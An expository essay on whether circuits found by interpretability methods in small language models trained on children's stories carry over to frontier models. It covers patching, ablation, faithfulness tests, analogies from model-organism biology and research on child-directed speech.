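# Do Mechanisms Found in Small Simplified-Language Models Transfer to Frontier Systems?

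## Small language models and how circuits are found in them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines and alters the numbers inside a neural network to work out how it produces its outputs. Most of this work now concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots. The largest models are very hard to analyze, so many researchers start with models thousands of times smaller, some trained only on stories for four-year-olds, and hope that their findings also hold in larger ones. Judging whether they do requires knowing what the small models are and what evidence is needed to show that one part of a model does a particular job.

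### How a language model predicts the next word

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It generates text by picking one of the more likely tokens, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have the same few kinds of parts whatever their size.

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Pythia-1B, an openly available model and the main example below, the list has 2,048 entries. The vectors then go through a stack of layers (16 in Pythia-1B), each containing two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head gives weights to the tokens so far and brings over a weighted mixture of what their vectors contain. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a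 time. It consists of thousands of simple units called neurons, each of which adds something to the vector when it detects a certain pattern there.

Neither component overwrites the vector. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the vector after layer *i* is

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where *a* is what the attention heads add and *m* is what the MLP adds. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, so a head in layer 13 can use something that a neuron wrote in layer 2. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into one score per token, called a logit, and the logits into probabilities.

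A model's parameters are the numbers that determine what each head and neuron does. Pythia-1B has about a billion of them. During pretraining, developers adjust the parameters over a large body of text so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that comes next. Chatbots then go through post-training, which is further training on data such as example conversations, ratings of answers and tasks with checkable solutions. Most of the small models that interpretability researchers study have only been pretrained.

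### Models trained on children's stories

Until 2023, a model with around 100 million parameters could barely write a coherent story. Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, suspected that the cause was the breadth of the training text, since a model trained on Wikipedia has to store a huge number of facts while it learns English. To build a much narrower corpus, they collected about 1,500 basic words, meant to approximate the vocabulary of a child of three or four, and drew one verb, one noun and one adjective at random for each story. They then asked GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to write a short story in very simple words that used all three, sometimes with an extra requirement such as a dialogue or a bad ending. One prompt combined "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient" with a bad ending, and GPT-3.5 produced a story about a girl whose roof falls in during a storm. The random words added variety, because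 without them the stories were much alike even at high randomness settings.

Models trained on this corpus wrote surprisingly well. Eldan and Li wrote about 50 story openings by hand, had each model continue them, and used GPT-4 to grade the results out of ten. A model with eight layers and vectors of 256 numbers, which they put below 10 million parameters, scored 7.7 for grammar and 8.0 for consistency with the opening. GPT-2 large, which has 774 million parameters and was trained on web pages, scored 6.4 and 6.0. The test favours the small models because they were trained only on children's stories. Whether the simple wording made the difference is a separate question.

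Given the question "Can cows fly?", the 1-million-parameter model had the mother answer "Yes, let's go!" A single-layer model with 21 million parameters wrote fluent sentences but confused its characters. When Lucy was stuck up a ladder, it wrote that Lucy herself "quickly climbed up the ladder and rescued Lucy". That model got some facts right but failed every prompt that tested consistency. Eldan and Li concluded that keeping track of context depends more on the number of layers, and factual knowledge more on the width of the vectors.

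Eldan and Li also claimed that their models were easier to interpret than large ones, and this claim made TinyStories popular in the field. Their evidence came from attention heads and neurons. The attention heads in a one-layer model feed almost directly into the output, so their roles should be easier to see. In one such model, the 16 heads seemed to have different roles. Some attended to tokens at a fixed distance, others to the names and objects that the story was about. To study neurons, they ran 20 stories through a 1-million-parameter model and listed the tokens that activated each neuron most. Of the first two neurons in the next-to-last layer, one responded to pronouns acting as subjects and the other to actions. The first two neurons they looked at in GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) had no apparent role.

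This comparison is thin evidence, and Eldan and Li call it "preliminary". It covers only a handful of neurons from each model. The GPT2-XL neurons came from layer 12 of 48, not from near the end, and the text was the kind the small model was trained on. Eldan and Li also didn't test whether switching off a neuron changed the model's behavior.

TinyStories nonetheless became a standard testing ground, and users soon found faults in it. Finke (2025), in *SimpleStories*, quotes a wish list from the safety organisation Apollo Research that describes the corpus as "very formulaic, small", with odd characters. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor. It reports that 59% of the stories in TinyStories contain the phrase "once upon a time", and that the corpus also has duplicates, encoding errors and some graphic violence.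 The replacement has about 2 million stories in English and as many in Japanese, all written by GPT-4o-mini. Each prompt set a theme, a topic, a style and a narrative device, and usually the first letter and part of speech of the opening word. These settings also serve as labels, which TinyStories lacked. The most common four-word phrase, "took a deep breath", appears in 7.5% of the new stories. The accompanying models have 1.25 to 35 million parameters, including the table that turns tokens into vectors. The parameter counts in the TinyStories model names exclude this table, so "TinyStories-33M" actually has 68 million parameters.

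Finke and colleagues say that their models are more interpretable as well. They trained a one-layer model on each corpus and examined the strongest direct links from an input token to an output token. In the TinyStories model, the strongest of roughly 10 million links ran from the start of the text to "once", and 6–10% of the outliers involved stray characters. In the SimpleStories model, the top links mostly joined pieces of a single word, such as "anx" and "iety". So quirks of a corpus end up in a model's weights, which matters for anyone generalising from such a model. It is much less clear that the SimpleStories model is easier to understand, and Finke and colleagues concede that there is still no good substitute for researchers' subjective judgment of interpretability.

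### Finding a circuit

In "The keys on the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is nearer. To predict the verb correctly, a model must somehow encode that the subject is plural and carry that information to the position where it predicts the verb. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a computation like this one.

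The search begins with a clean input, "The keys on the cabinet", and a corrupted one, "The key on the cabinet". They differ only in the number of the subject, so any difference inside the model between the two runs comes from that change. Changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" instead would trace what the model does with the distracting noun. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) suggests that corrupting different words can point to different components.

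Researchers then choose a score, usually the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", which should be positive on the clean input and negative on the corrupted one. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer this difference to the probability of "are". If a component makes every verb more likely, it raises both logits, and its effect cancels out in the difference. The logits are also close to a simple sum of what the components write to the residual stream, so the score can pick up partial contributions.

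Then the researcher patches:

1. Run the model on the corrupted input and save its internal values.
2. Run it on the clean input, but at one place (say, the output of one attention head) overwrite the value with the saved one.
3. See how far the score has moved, and repeat for every other component of interest.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, did this with Pythia-1B and sentences like "The keys to the cabinet". The average score in favour of the right verb was 3.48, which makes the right form roughly 32 times as probable as the wrong one. With the subject's number switched, the score was −3.48. When they swapped only the output of one head in layer 13, it fell to −1.25. To put such results on a common scale, researchers often divide by the gap between the two unpatched runs, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a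 text on deep learning theory, describes:

$$\frac{3.48 - (-1.25)}{3.48 - (-3.48)} \approx 68\%$$

One head out of 128 thus accounts for about two thirds of the switch.

The direction of a patch can change what it reveals. Suppose two heads both carry the number of the subject, and the model needs only one of them to choose the right verb. Corrupting one head in a clean run has no effect because the other still works, but restoring either one in a corrupted run brings the right verb back. If the model needs both heads, corrupting either one in a clean run causes an error, and restoring only one in a corrupted run doesn't fix it. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat corrupting part of a clean run as a test of what is necessary, and restoring part of a corrupted run as a test of what is sufficient.

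Ablation is related to patching but less precise. The researcher replaces a component's output with zero or, better, with its average over many sentences. Using the average keeps what is the same in all the sentences and removes only what varies, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*.

With these tools, Yao and colleagues narrowed the agreement circuit down to 18 neurons and the one head. Ten neurons at the subject amplify its number, mostly by responding strongly to plurals. The head carries the result to the last word before the verb, where the other eight neurons adjust the logits of the verb forms, though a few push in the wrong direction. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages cut the score from 3.48 to 0.76, a loss of 78%. Replacing them with those from the other sentence took the score to −2.29,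 83% of the way to a full reversal. The circuit did nearly as well on sentences from Wikipedia, but it failed on templates with an added adverb. Building it also involved hand-picking and several judgment calls. Yao and colleagues do not regard it as the complete mechanism, since a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry the signal.

### How well a circuit accounts for the behaviour

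The usual test of a finished circuit turns ablation around. The researcher keeps the circuit, ablates everything else and checks how much of the behaviour survives. This is faithfulness, which Arora and colleagues define as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m(M)* is the average score of the full model, *m(C)* the score with only the circuit intact, and *m(∅)* the score with everything ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone matches the full model. A companion measure, completeness, ablates the circuit itself and ought to come out near 0. (The 78% that Yao and colleagues report is close in spirit to completeness. They avoided faithfulness because it is hard to say what "everything else" is when one is testing a single component.)

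Readable circuits can have low faithfulness. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) presents a circuit for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. The circuit's units are features, which are patterns that a second network has extracted from the model's activations. The circuit appears to detect the subject's number and promote matching verbs. It has 86 nodes, few enough for people to label by hand, but its faithfulness is 0.21.

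The size of a circuit also depends on the units into which researchers divide the model. For agreement in Pythia-70M, *RelP* (2025) reports that explaining half the behaviour takes roughly 1,500 neurons, while about 100 features explain most of it. Yet Arora and colleagues reached near-perfect faithfulness with around 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a model more than a hundred times larger. They used a better method for ranking neurons, and they measured activity inside the MLP rather than at its output, a choice that by itself shrank their circuits about a hundredfold. Differences in circuit size between studies may therefore result more from the methods than from the models.

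Faithfulness scores are sensitive to how they are measured. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. When they varied the procedure on published circuits, the scores often changed a great deal. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, notes that faithfulness is "often defined ad hoc". Even a reliable score shows only what a circuit can support by itself, as *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out. The intact model may not depend much on that circuit, because other components can take over when it is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which such backups compensated for about 70% of the loss.

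### Why researchers work on small models

Researchers study small language models partly because they can be trained quickly. Eldan and Li could train any of their main models on a single graphics processor within 30 hours, and Finke and colleagues needed 12 hours on a newer one. This makes it practical to train the same model again from a different random start, change the corpus, or save a copy at every stage of training. Small models can also be easier to access. The weights, training text and code of SimpleStories are all public, whereas outsiders rarely see the weights of the most capable commercial models.

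Small models also make exhaustive testing feasible. The smallest SimpleStories model has four layers with four heads each, so a researcher can patch all 16 heads and all 120 pairs of heads in an afternoon. Pythia-1B has 131,072 MLP neurons, which form more than 8 billion pairs, and it is a small fraction of the size of a leading model.

The small size and simple training text that make these models convenient to study also limit the circuits they form. Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025), who used TinyStories in *Self-Ablating Transformers*, did not expect highly intricate circuits to form on such text. The models in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), with five layers and vectors of 256 numbers, developed neurons for surface syntax, the states of characters and simple story conventions, but abstract reasoning and world knowledge were beyond their scale. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect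 Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) argues that large models may have needlessly complicated circuits because they must do many things at once, and that training on one narrow task can reveal a leaner mechanism. Studying a narrow model is therefore a good way to learn how a task can be done, but the mechanism it reveals might not be the one a large model uses.

Some findings may carry over between models. In Pythia-1B, nearly all of what the layer-13 head contributes to agreement passes along a single direction in its output, and *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) describes a head in Google's Gemma 2B that also writes the subject's number in a single direction. But both models learned from ordinary text, and both are far from the frontier. It is unclear what, if anything, an equally simple agreement circuit in a 5-million-parameter model trained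 only on children's stories would tell us about how the most capable deployed systems choose between "is" and "are".

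## What counts as the same mechanism, and what the inference needs

In Pythia-1B, the head that carries the subject's number to the verb is in layer 13. A four-layer story model has no head at that position. So anyone who claims that the two models handle agreement in the same way must mean something looser than "with the same parts", and the evidence required depends heavily on how much looser.

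Listing a mechanism's parts isn't enough to identify it in another model, even one with the same architecture. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a paper that reports two "noun phrase heads" in Pythia-14M, heads 1 and 2 of layer 4, which link words like "quick" and "brown" to "fox". If someone retrained the model from a different random start, there would be no reason to expect heads 1 and 2 to do this job, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Head 2 is no closer to head 1 than to head 4. Whatever carries over to the new model has to be described without relying on head numbers.

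### Five ways in which circuits can correspond

Neuroscientists have a similar problem, since no two brains are alike. They compare cells by traits such as function, connections and gene expression. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five such axes for comparing circuits.

Functional correspondence is the minimum, and means that the two circuits do the same job. For example, disabling either one might impair its model's ability to match adjectives to their nouns. Circuits correspond developmentally if they appear at a similar point in training, say after each model has trained on 2 billion tokens. They correspond positionally if they are at a similar depth, either absolute (both in layer 3) or relative (both halfway through the layers). They correspond relationally if they connect to other parts of their models in similar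 ways. For example, noun phrase heads might take their input from heads that attend to the previous token in every model. Configurational correspondence, the most speculative of the five, would mean that the circuits occupy the same region in the space of possible weights or activations.

Trott considers only the functional axis strictly necessary, because different systems often do the same job in different ways. The other axes affect how confident one should be that two circuits with the same function are internally similar.

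Trott tried out two of the axes on about the simplest mechanism a transformer can have, a head that attends to the token just before the current one. The Pythia models suit this because their developers trained each of several sizes repeatedly from different random starts, or seeds, and saved copies along the way. Trott took nine seeds each of the models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, 36 models in all, and ran ten English stories through 16 saved copies of each. Every head received a score:

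$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{\alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \dots + \alpha_n}{n-1}$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens in a sentence, and *α<sub>t</sub>* is the share of head *h*'s attention at token *t* that goes to the previous token. The sum starts at the second token because the first has nothing before it. A head that always gave all its attention to the previous token would score 1.

Such heads appeared at about the same point in training in all four model sizes. The highest score in each model began to climb at around step 1,000, after roughly 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models, with training step as the only input, accounted for 95% of the variation. Scores in the larger models began to climb slightly earlier, rose faster and ended higher. The layer where the heads appeared was much less consistent. In the 14M model they emerged in layer 3 in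 some seeds and in layer 4 in others, and across sizes they tended only weakly towards the middle layers.

Four sizes of model develop a mechanism on nearly the same schedule, which is encouraging. But Trott measured only where heads attend and didn't ablate any of them, so their function is a reasonable assumption. Shared timing is also rather weak evidence that the mechanisms are the same, because several kinds of circuit begin to form between about 2 and 10 billion tokens. All 36 models also learned from the same text. Trott deliberately chose an easy case, reasoning that if correspondence failed here, there would be little hope for anything more complicated.

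### Behaviour, representation, algorithm and components

The axes provide ways to compare circuits, but "the same mechanism" can still mean several things. In the earlier agreement example, two models share a behaviour if both continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are". They could still work very differently inside, since one might only have learned that "are" tends to follow soon after "keys".

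Two models share a representation if both encode whether a subject is singular or plural, for instance along one direction in their activations. Researchers can often read such information out of a model that doesn't use it, so a shared representation doesn't establish a shared process.

Saying that two models share an algorithm is a stronger claim than saying they share a behaviour or a representation. It means that both carry grammatical number from the subject to the verb by the same steps. Another model could have the same behaviour and representation but use a different algorithm, such as copying the number of the nearest noun and correcting it whenever the model detects a preposition. The two algorithms would probably produce different mistakes on unusual sentences.

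Finally, the models may share a set of components, so that a head in one corresponds to a head in the other. This often breaks down even when the algorithm is the same, because an algorithm need not respect the boundaries between heads. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into thousands of small pieces. One head in that model looked like a textbook previous-token head. But a single pair of pieces, which spanned the whole layer, turned out to produce attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. When the researchers ablated one of the two, that attention fell sharply in every head that had paid it. Anyone matching this model to another head by head would be matching fragments. (Trott's score, which follows the best single head in each model, has the same blind spot.)

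The algorithm is the level that matters most for predicting what a large model will do. Knowing it lets us predict behavior on untested sentences, and it can be the same in a 4-layer model and a 100-layer model.

### Four premises

Suppose a researcher finds an agreement circuit in a 5-million-parameter model trained on SimpleStories and concludes that a frontier system chooses between "is" and "are" by the same algorithm. This inference needs four premises.

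1. Identification: the small model really uses this circuit. The premise fails if the researcher has found parts that can produce the right verb on their own, while the intact model mostly relies on others.
2. Text: the simplified corpus did not produce the circuit as an artefact. If the stories hardly ever put a second noun between subject and verb, a model can get by with copying the number of the nearest noun, and that is the circuit it will have.
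3. Size: growth does not replace the circuit. A larger model has room for a better method, and might drop the small model's shortcut or never learn it.
4. Role: the circuit does the same job in the large model. It could survive there but handle only short sentences, with other parts doing most of the work, or post-training could change what its output is used for.

If any of these premises fails, the conclusion might still be true, but the small model is no longer evidence for it. Researchers can test the identification premise inside the small model alone, and the text premise by training on different text. Settling the size and role premises requires some evidence from larger models.

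There is a trade-off between the first two, because a restricted corpus makes identification easier but the text premise harder to defend. Researchers usually study agreement in a large model on a narrow set of prompts, and the circuit they find may look different once broader text activates other circuits that overlap with it. With a model trained only on simple stories, they can check the circuit against the full range of its training text.

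### Whether a model really uses its circuit

Ablation and faithfulness tests are the usual evidence for identification. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked for two more properties. A task's circuit should be consistent, meaning that roughly the same parts matter across examples, and specific, meaning that removing it hurts performance on that task more than removing another task's circuit would.

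They tested both on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice science questions and indirect object identification (completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary"). For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much each part of the model mattered and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit was the set of parts kept in at least half of its examples. They did this twice, first with whole attention heads and MLP blocks as the parts, then with individual MLP neurons.

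Neither version was both consistent and specific. With heads and blocks, the circuits were consistent. For the median model and task, 89% of the circuit for a single example belonged to the task's circuit. But they were hardly specific, since ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With neurons, that gap rose to 29 points, but only about 4% of each example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit. In one of the models, circuits built from features behaved much like those built from neurons.

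Specificity is low because the coarse circuits overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 parts, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of the heads mostly attended to the start of the text, which suggests a general-purpose role. Li and Subramani note that such sharing may be how models are really organised, with a few reusable operations that serve many tasks. That seems plausible, but it makes overlap weaker evidence of a shared mechanism. If the circuits for addition and for science questions in one model share most of their parts, then finding similar parts behind agreement in two models is little evidence that they share a mechanism specific to agreement.

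The circuit also depended on the method used to find it. Li and Subramani used two techniques that estimate the effects of patching without running every patch. On the same task in the same model, the two techniques produced circuits with an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. One of the techniques gave a higher overlap, 0.56, between circuits for two different tasks. Some of the disagreement between techniques may be estimation error. Still, a study that finds a circuit in a small model with one technique and looks for it in a large model with the other could easily report a difference between the models that doesn't exist.

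Two models can also seem to share a mechanism when they don't. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers of about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short logical proofs, and compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were forced to zero. The lists of the ten most important attention heads in each model overlapped heavily. But many heads had equal scores, and a fixed rule had broken the ties. When Sheng and Fu broke them at random instead, the overlap dropped sharply. Overlap was also low when they compared connections between components rather than heads, sometimes near chance.

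Sheng and Fu also report a more positive result. Some proofs needed a single rule, such as proving "p and q" from p and q, while others needed a combination of rules, such as proving "(p and q) or r". In the sparse model, they removed the parts of the circuit for combined proofs that were not in the circuits for the single rules. Accuracy fell on the combined proofs and mostly held up on the single-rule proofs. So specific circuits can be found, at least in a sparse model trained on one narrow family of tasks.

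### Ablation against an adversary

Bushnaq and colleagues have a more basic worry about the standard faithfulness test, which removes everything outside the circuit at once, in one particular way. If two parts push the output in opposite directions and cancel out, removing both changes nothing. Both then appear idle, although removing either one alone would shift the prediction.

Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, is meant to rule this out. It begins by writing each weight matrix of the model as a sum of very simple pieces:

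$$W \approx \sum_c \vec{U}_c \vec{V}_c^{\top}$$

Each piece reads one direction of its input (*V*) and writes one direction of output (*U*). A second network assigns every piece an importance *g* between 0 and 1 at each token. A piece with importance 1 must stay fully on. The others can be turned down to any level between *g* and 1, in any combination, and the model's output should barely change. There are too many combinations to try them all, so an adversary searches for the ones that change the output most, and training adjusts the pieces and their importances until even these have little effect. In the 67-million-parameter model, this left about 10,000 pieces in use, of which around 205 matter at a typical token.

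Bushnaq and colleagues used the pieces to study the prompt "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Like other circuit-finding methods, theirs first looked for the smallest set of pieces that would preserve this prediction with everything else switched off. Six pieces were enough, and their roles were easy to interpret. Four carried the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and two responded to the verb and favoured a pronoun. With only these six active, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. The same six also worked for "The lady lost her crown".

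Then the researchers let the adversary choose how far to turn down the other pieces, and the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. When they repeated the search for a circuit that could withstand the adversary, the circuit grew from 6 pieces to 150, and the worst-case probability was 0.443. The original six pieces promote "her" but do nothing to hold back the parts of the model that would predict something else. The better-than-original score was therefore a warning sign that the circuit had left those parts out.

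Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a large share of published circuits have this problem, since most methods never test against an adversary. Their evidence is indirect. When they pruned their own pieces without an adversary, the result failed, but they didn't run the test on other groups' circuits. Their own decomposition also holds up only against a weak adversary. With 20 steps of search the damage was moderate, but with 320 steps the output bore little relation to the original. They argue that complete robustness would be the wrong goal, because a strong enough adversary can exploit random noise in parts that are effectively idle. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

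A researcher testing for transfer would naturally look for the six-piece circuit in a larger model, because it is small, readable and sufficient. Finding it there would show that both models can link "princess" to "her" by a similar route, but not that either model reaches its prediction mainly that way.

### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists have argued for decades about when a result in one species holds in another. They call a species studied in place of others a model organism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* notes that early work on fruit flies, rats and mice concerned basic biological processes, and that these animals only gradually became stand-ins for other species.

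The philosopher Daniel Steel described the central difficulty in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews the book with language models partly in mind. Assuming that results carry over unless there is a reason to think otherwise would make extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least, because they wouldn't know of any differences. A better rule would require evidence that the model organism and the target work alike in the relevant respects. But getting that evidence requires studying the mechanism in the target, which seems to make the model organism unnecessary, a problem Steel calls the extrapolator's circle.

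Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. The researcher works out the whole mechanism in the model organism, step by step, and then checks the target only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. If early differences can affect the outcome only by causing later differences, checking a late stage may be enough.

The main example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by moulds. They cause cancer in rats, but studies had not found the same effect in mice. People exposed to them get more cancer, but that is only a correlation, and a trial would be unethical. To find out whether humans are more like rats or mice in this respect, researchers compared how the three species process the toxin. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three. In the second, mice neutralised the toxin very effectively, while rats and humans did not. The toxin's product then bound to DNA in rat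 liver cells and caused a characteristic mutation, which also appeared in human cells in the laboratory. Steel concludes that the rat is the better model for humans.

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, reply that this is still circular, because each comparison needed a study of human metabolism or human cells, and those studies made the rats redundant. This seems too strong. As Howick and colleagues point out, the human studies used blood samples and did not measure whether anyone got cancer. The rats supplied the link from metabolism to tumours, which nobody could test in people.

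Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that checking a late stage works only if nothing bypasses it. Doctors once gave certain heart patients drugs that suppress extra heartbeats, on the well-supported theory that fewer extra beats would mean fewer sudden deaths. In a trial with 1,827 patients, 4.5% of those taking either of two of these drugs died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, against 1.2% on placebo. The drugs had triggered some other mechanism that nobody suspected.

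For a language model, comparative process tracing might mean mapping the whole agreement circuit in a small model, then running a few patches in a larger one at the step most likely to differ, such as carrying the subject's number past an intervening noun. A match in the final vector at the position before the verb would be almost no evidence of how the number got there, because everything a transformer has worked out must reach that vector, whatever algorithm it uses. The informative stages are earlier, where backup heads and parallel routes are a real possibility.

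Biologists extrapolating from rats to humans have the advantage that both species inherited much of their machinery from a common ancestor. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* compares descent with three other grounds for extrapolation and concludes that extrapolation is more reliable the more directly it establishes shared mechanisms. Separately trained language models have no such shared inheritance. They are alike only to the extent that similar designs, objectives and training text push them towards the same solution, and simplified corpora make the text less similar. However, models are easier to experiment on, because anyone with a model's weights can inspect its internals and run whatever experiments they like.

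### How much one small model should change your mind

A made-up example shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that a certain large model contains a particular circuit. If it does, you expect to find the circuit in a small story model 80% of the time. If it doesn't, you still expect to find it 40% of the time, because the simple text might have produced it, or the small model might use a shortcut that larger ones drop, or the search might turn up something that isn't really there. You look, and you find it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the large model has the circuit is now

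$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.24}{0.52} \approx 0.46$$

In 1,000 cases like this, 300 large models would have the circuit, and the small model would show it in 240 of them. Another 700 large models would lack it, and the small model would show it in 280 of those anyway. So after a successful search it is still slightly more likely than not that the large model lacks the circuit. (A failed search would have lowered the probability to about 0.13, so looking was worthwhile.)

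The result depends mostly on the 40%. If careful controls lowered it to 10%, the same finding would raise the probability to 0.77. If the method finds a circuit of this kind in 70% of small models regardless, the probability only reaches 0.33. The premises affect the calculation through the value that replaces the 40%, because doubts about identification, text and size all make it more likely that the small model shows a circuit that the large one lacks.

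Studying more small models adds less evidence if they all share a training corpus. Suppose you train ten on the same corpus from different seeds and find the circuit in every one. If these were ten independent tests, each would double the odds, and the probability would rise to 0.998. But if the corpus produces the circuit as an artefact, it is likely to do so in all ten. In the extreme case where the corpus alone determines whether the circuit appears, ten models provide the same evidence as one, and the probability is still 0.46.

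The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but even a little dependence weakens the result considerably. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the corpus determines the outcome for all ten models together, and that otherwise they are independent. The probability is then about 0.65. If the chance of a shared outcome is one in two, the probability falls to 0.49. Ten independent false positives would occur only about once in 10,000 tries, so when the large model lacks the circuit and all ten small ones have it, a shared cause is by far the most likely explanation.

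In Trott's measurements, the curves of previous-token attention over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes. Curves that start low, rise and level off correlate highly almost regardless of other differences, so these numbers shouldn't go into the formula directly. But they suggest that a ninth seed adds very little information about timing. Extra seeds are still useful for ruling out that the circuit was a fluke of one random start. Training the ten models on several different corpora would be a better test of the corpus's effect.

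### Why not just study the large model?

One objection is that researchers who want to know how a particular large model works should study that model directly. Small models would then be useful at most for practice, and as automated tools improve, researchers could search for circuits in each new system as it comes out.

Trott replies that the field has generally aimed at findings that hold across models, and that its work would be far harder without them. Trott quotes an essay by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah and colleagues, who wrote that if circuits were mostly not universal, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Trott also argues that even if automated tools could map every model, people would need some account of when and how models resemble each other to make sense of the results.

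These are good reasons to want a theory of generalisation, but not to trust a small-model circuit over direct examination of the frontier system. For a developer with full access to its own system, direct examination is clearly better evidence. Extrapolation matters mainly to people without that access. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, including Trott, argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) that restrictions on information about how models are built and deployed threaten reliable inference from research on them. Cost limits even developers, who won't train a frontier system nine times to see whether a circuit recurs, or retrain it without children's stories to see whether the circuit disappears.

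Direct study also does not make the identification premise more secure. Li and Subramani failed to find circuits that were both consistent and specific in models with billions of parameters, to which they had full access. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the strictest test described here on a four-layer model, and they list scaling it up as future work.

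## What restricted input teaches children and what it does not

A model trained only on simple stories can miss whatever the stories leave out, which is why the text premise needs defending. Children face a similar problem, since adults speak to toddlers in short, repetitive sentences, yet nearly all toddlers grow up to speak the full language. Linguists and psychologists have argued since the 1960s about how much of children's success this speech explains. They have also studied cases that would be unethical to create, such as deaf children who grow up without a sign language.

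### How adults talk to toddlers

*A construction based analysis of child directed speech* (Cameron-Faulkner, Lieven and Tomasello, 2003) gives the most detailed count of the sentence types English-speaking mothers use with young children. It classifies about 17,000 utterances from 12 mothers to their two-year-olds. Only about 15% had the textbook order of subject, verb and object, as in "The dog chased the ball". Another 76% were questions, commands, fragments such as "in the box", or sentences built around a form of "be", such as "That's a dog". Roughly 6% had more than one clause.

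The mothers also began 45% of their utterances with one of just 17 words, and 51% with one of 52 short phrases, such as "Are you", "Let's" and "What did". The children used many of the same phrases, in some cases with relative frequencies similar to their own mothers'.

English word order is rigid, so some of this repetition might come from the language and not from the situation. In Russian, all 24 orders of the words in "I saw my brother" are in principle grammatical. In *Lexically Restricted Utterances in Russian, German, and English Child-Directed Speech*, Stoll, Abbot-Smith and Lieven (2009) therefore counted the one- to three-word openings that each mother used at least four times. English mothers had 143 such openings on average, which began 86% of their utterances. German mothers had 97, which began 80%, and Russian mothers had 78, which began 70%. Russian speech to children is a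 little more varied, but far less varied than Russian grammar would allow.

Speech to children is simpler than speech to adults in other ways. In the 1970s Newport, Gleitman and Gleitman found that mothers' utterances averaged a little over four words when they spoke to their young daughters and about twelve when they spoke to a researcher. Gathercole and Hoff write in *Input and the Acquisition of Language* that speech to children is also slower, higher in pitch and highly grammatical. Its grammaticality surprised some linguists because Noam Chomsky had described the speech children hear as full of errors.

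TinyStories resembles this speech mainly in its vocabulary. It consists of connected stories, made mostly of complete statements about people who aren't there. A mother talking to a two-year-old mostly asks questions, gives instructions and names things they can both see. So even if researchers knew exactly what speech to children teaches, they couldn't assume that simple stories teach the same things.

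### What changes when the input changes

If input shapes grammar, children whose mothers talk differently should develop differently. Newport, Gleitman and Gleitman (1977) tested this in *Mother, I'd Rather Do It Myself*. They recorded 15 mothers with their one- to two-year-old daughters, and again six months later. They then correlated the mothers' speech in the first session with the daughters' progress between sessions, adjusting for each girl's age and starting level.

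Most of the correlations were weak. How quickly the girls came to use longer utterances, or more nouns and verbs in each one, was only weakly related to how their mothers spoke. Auxiliary verbs such as "will" and "can" were an exception. Girls whose mothers asked more yes/no questions gained them faster (a correlation of 0.88), and girls whose mothers gave more commands gained them more slowly (−0.55). A plausible reason is that the auxiliary comes first in a question such as "Will you eat it?", where it is easy to hear, but shrinks to a single consonant in "You'll eat it". The researchers concluded that input affects the parts of grammar that vary between languages much more than the parts that all languages share, such as using nouns and verbs to express who did what.

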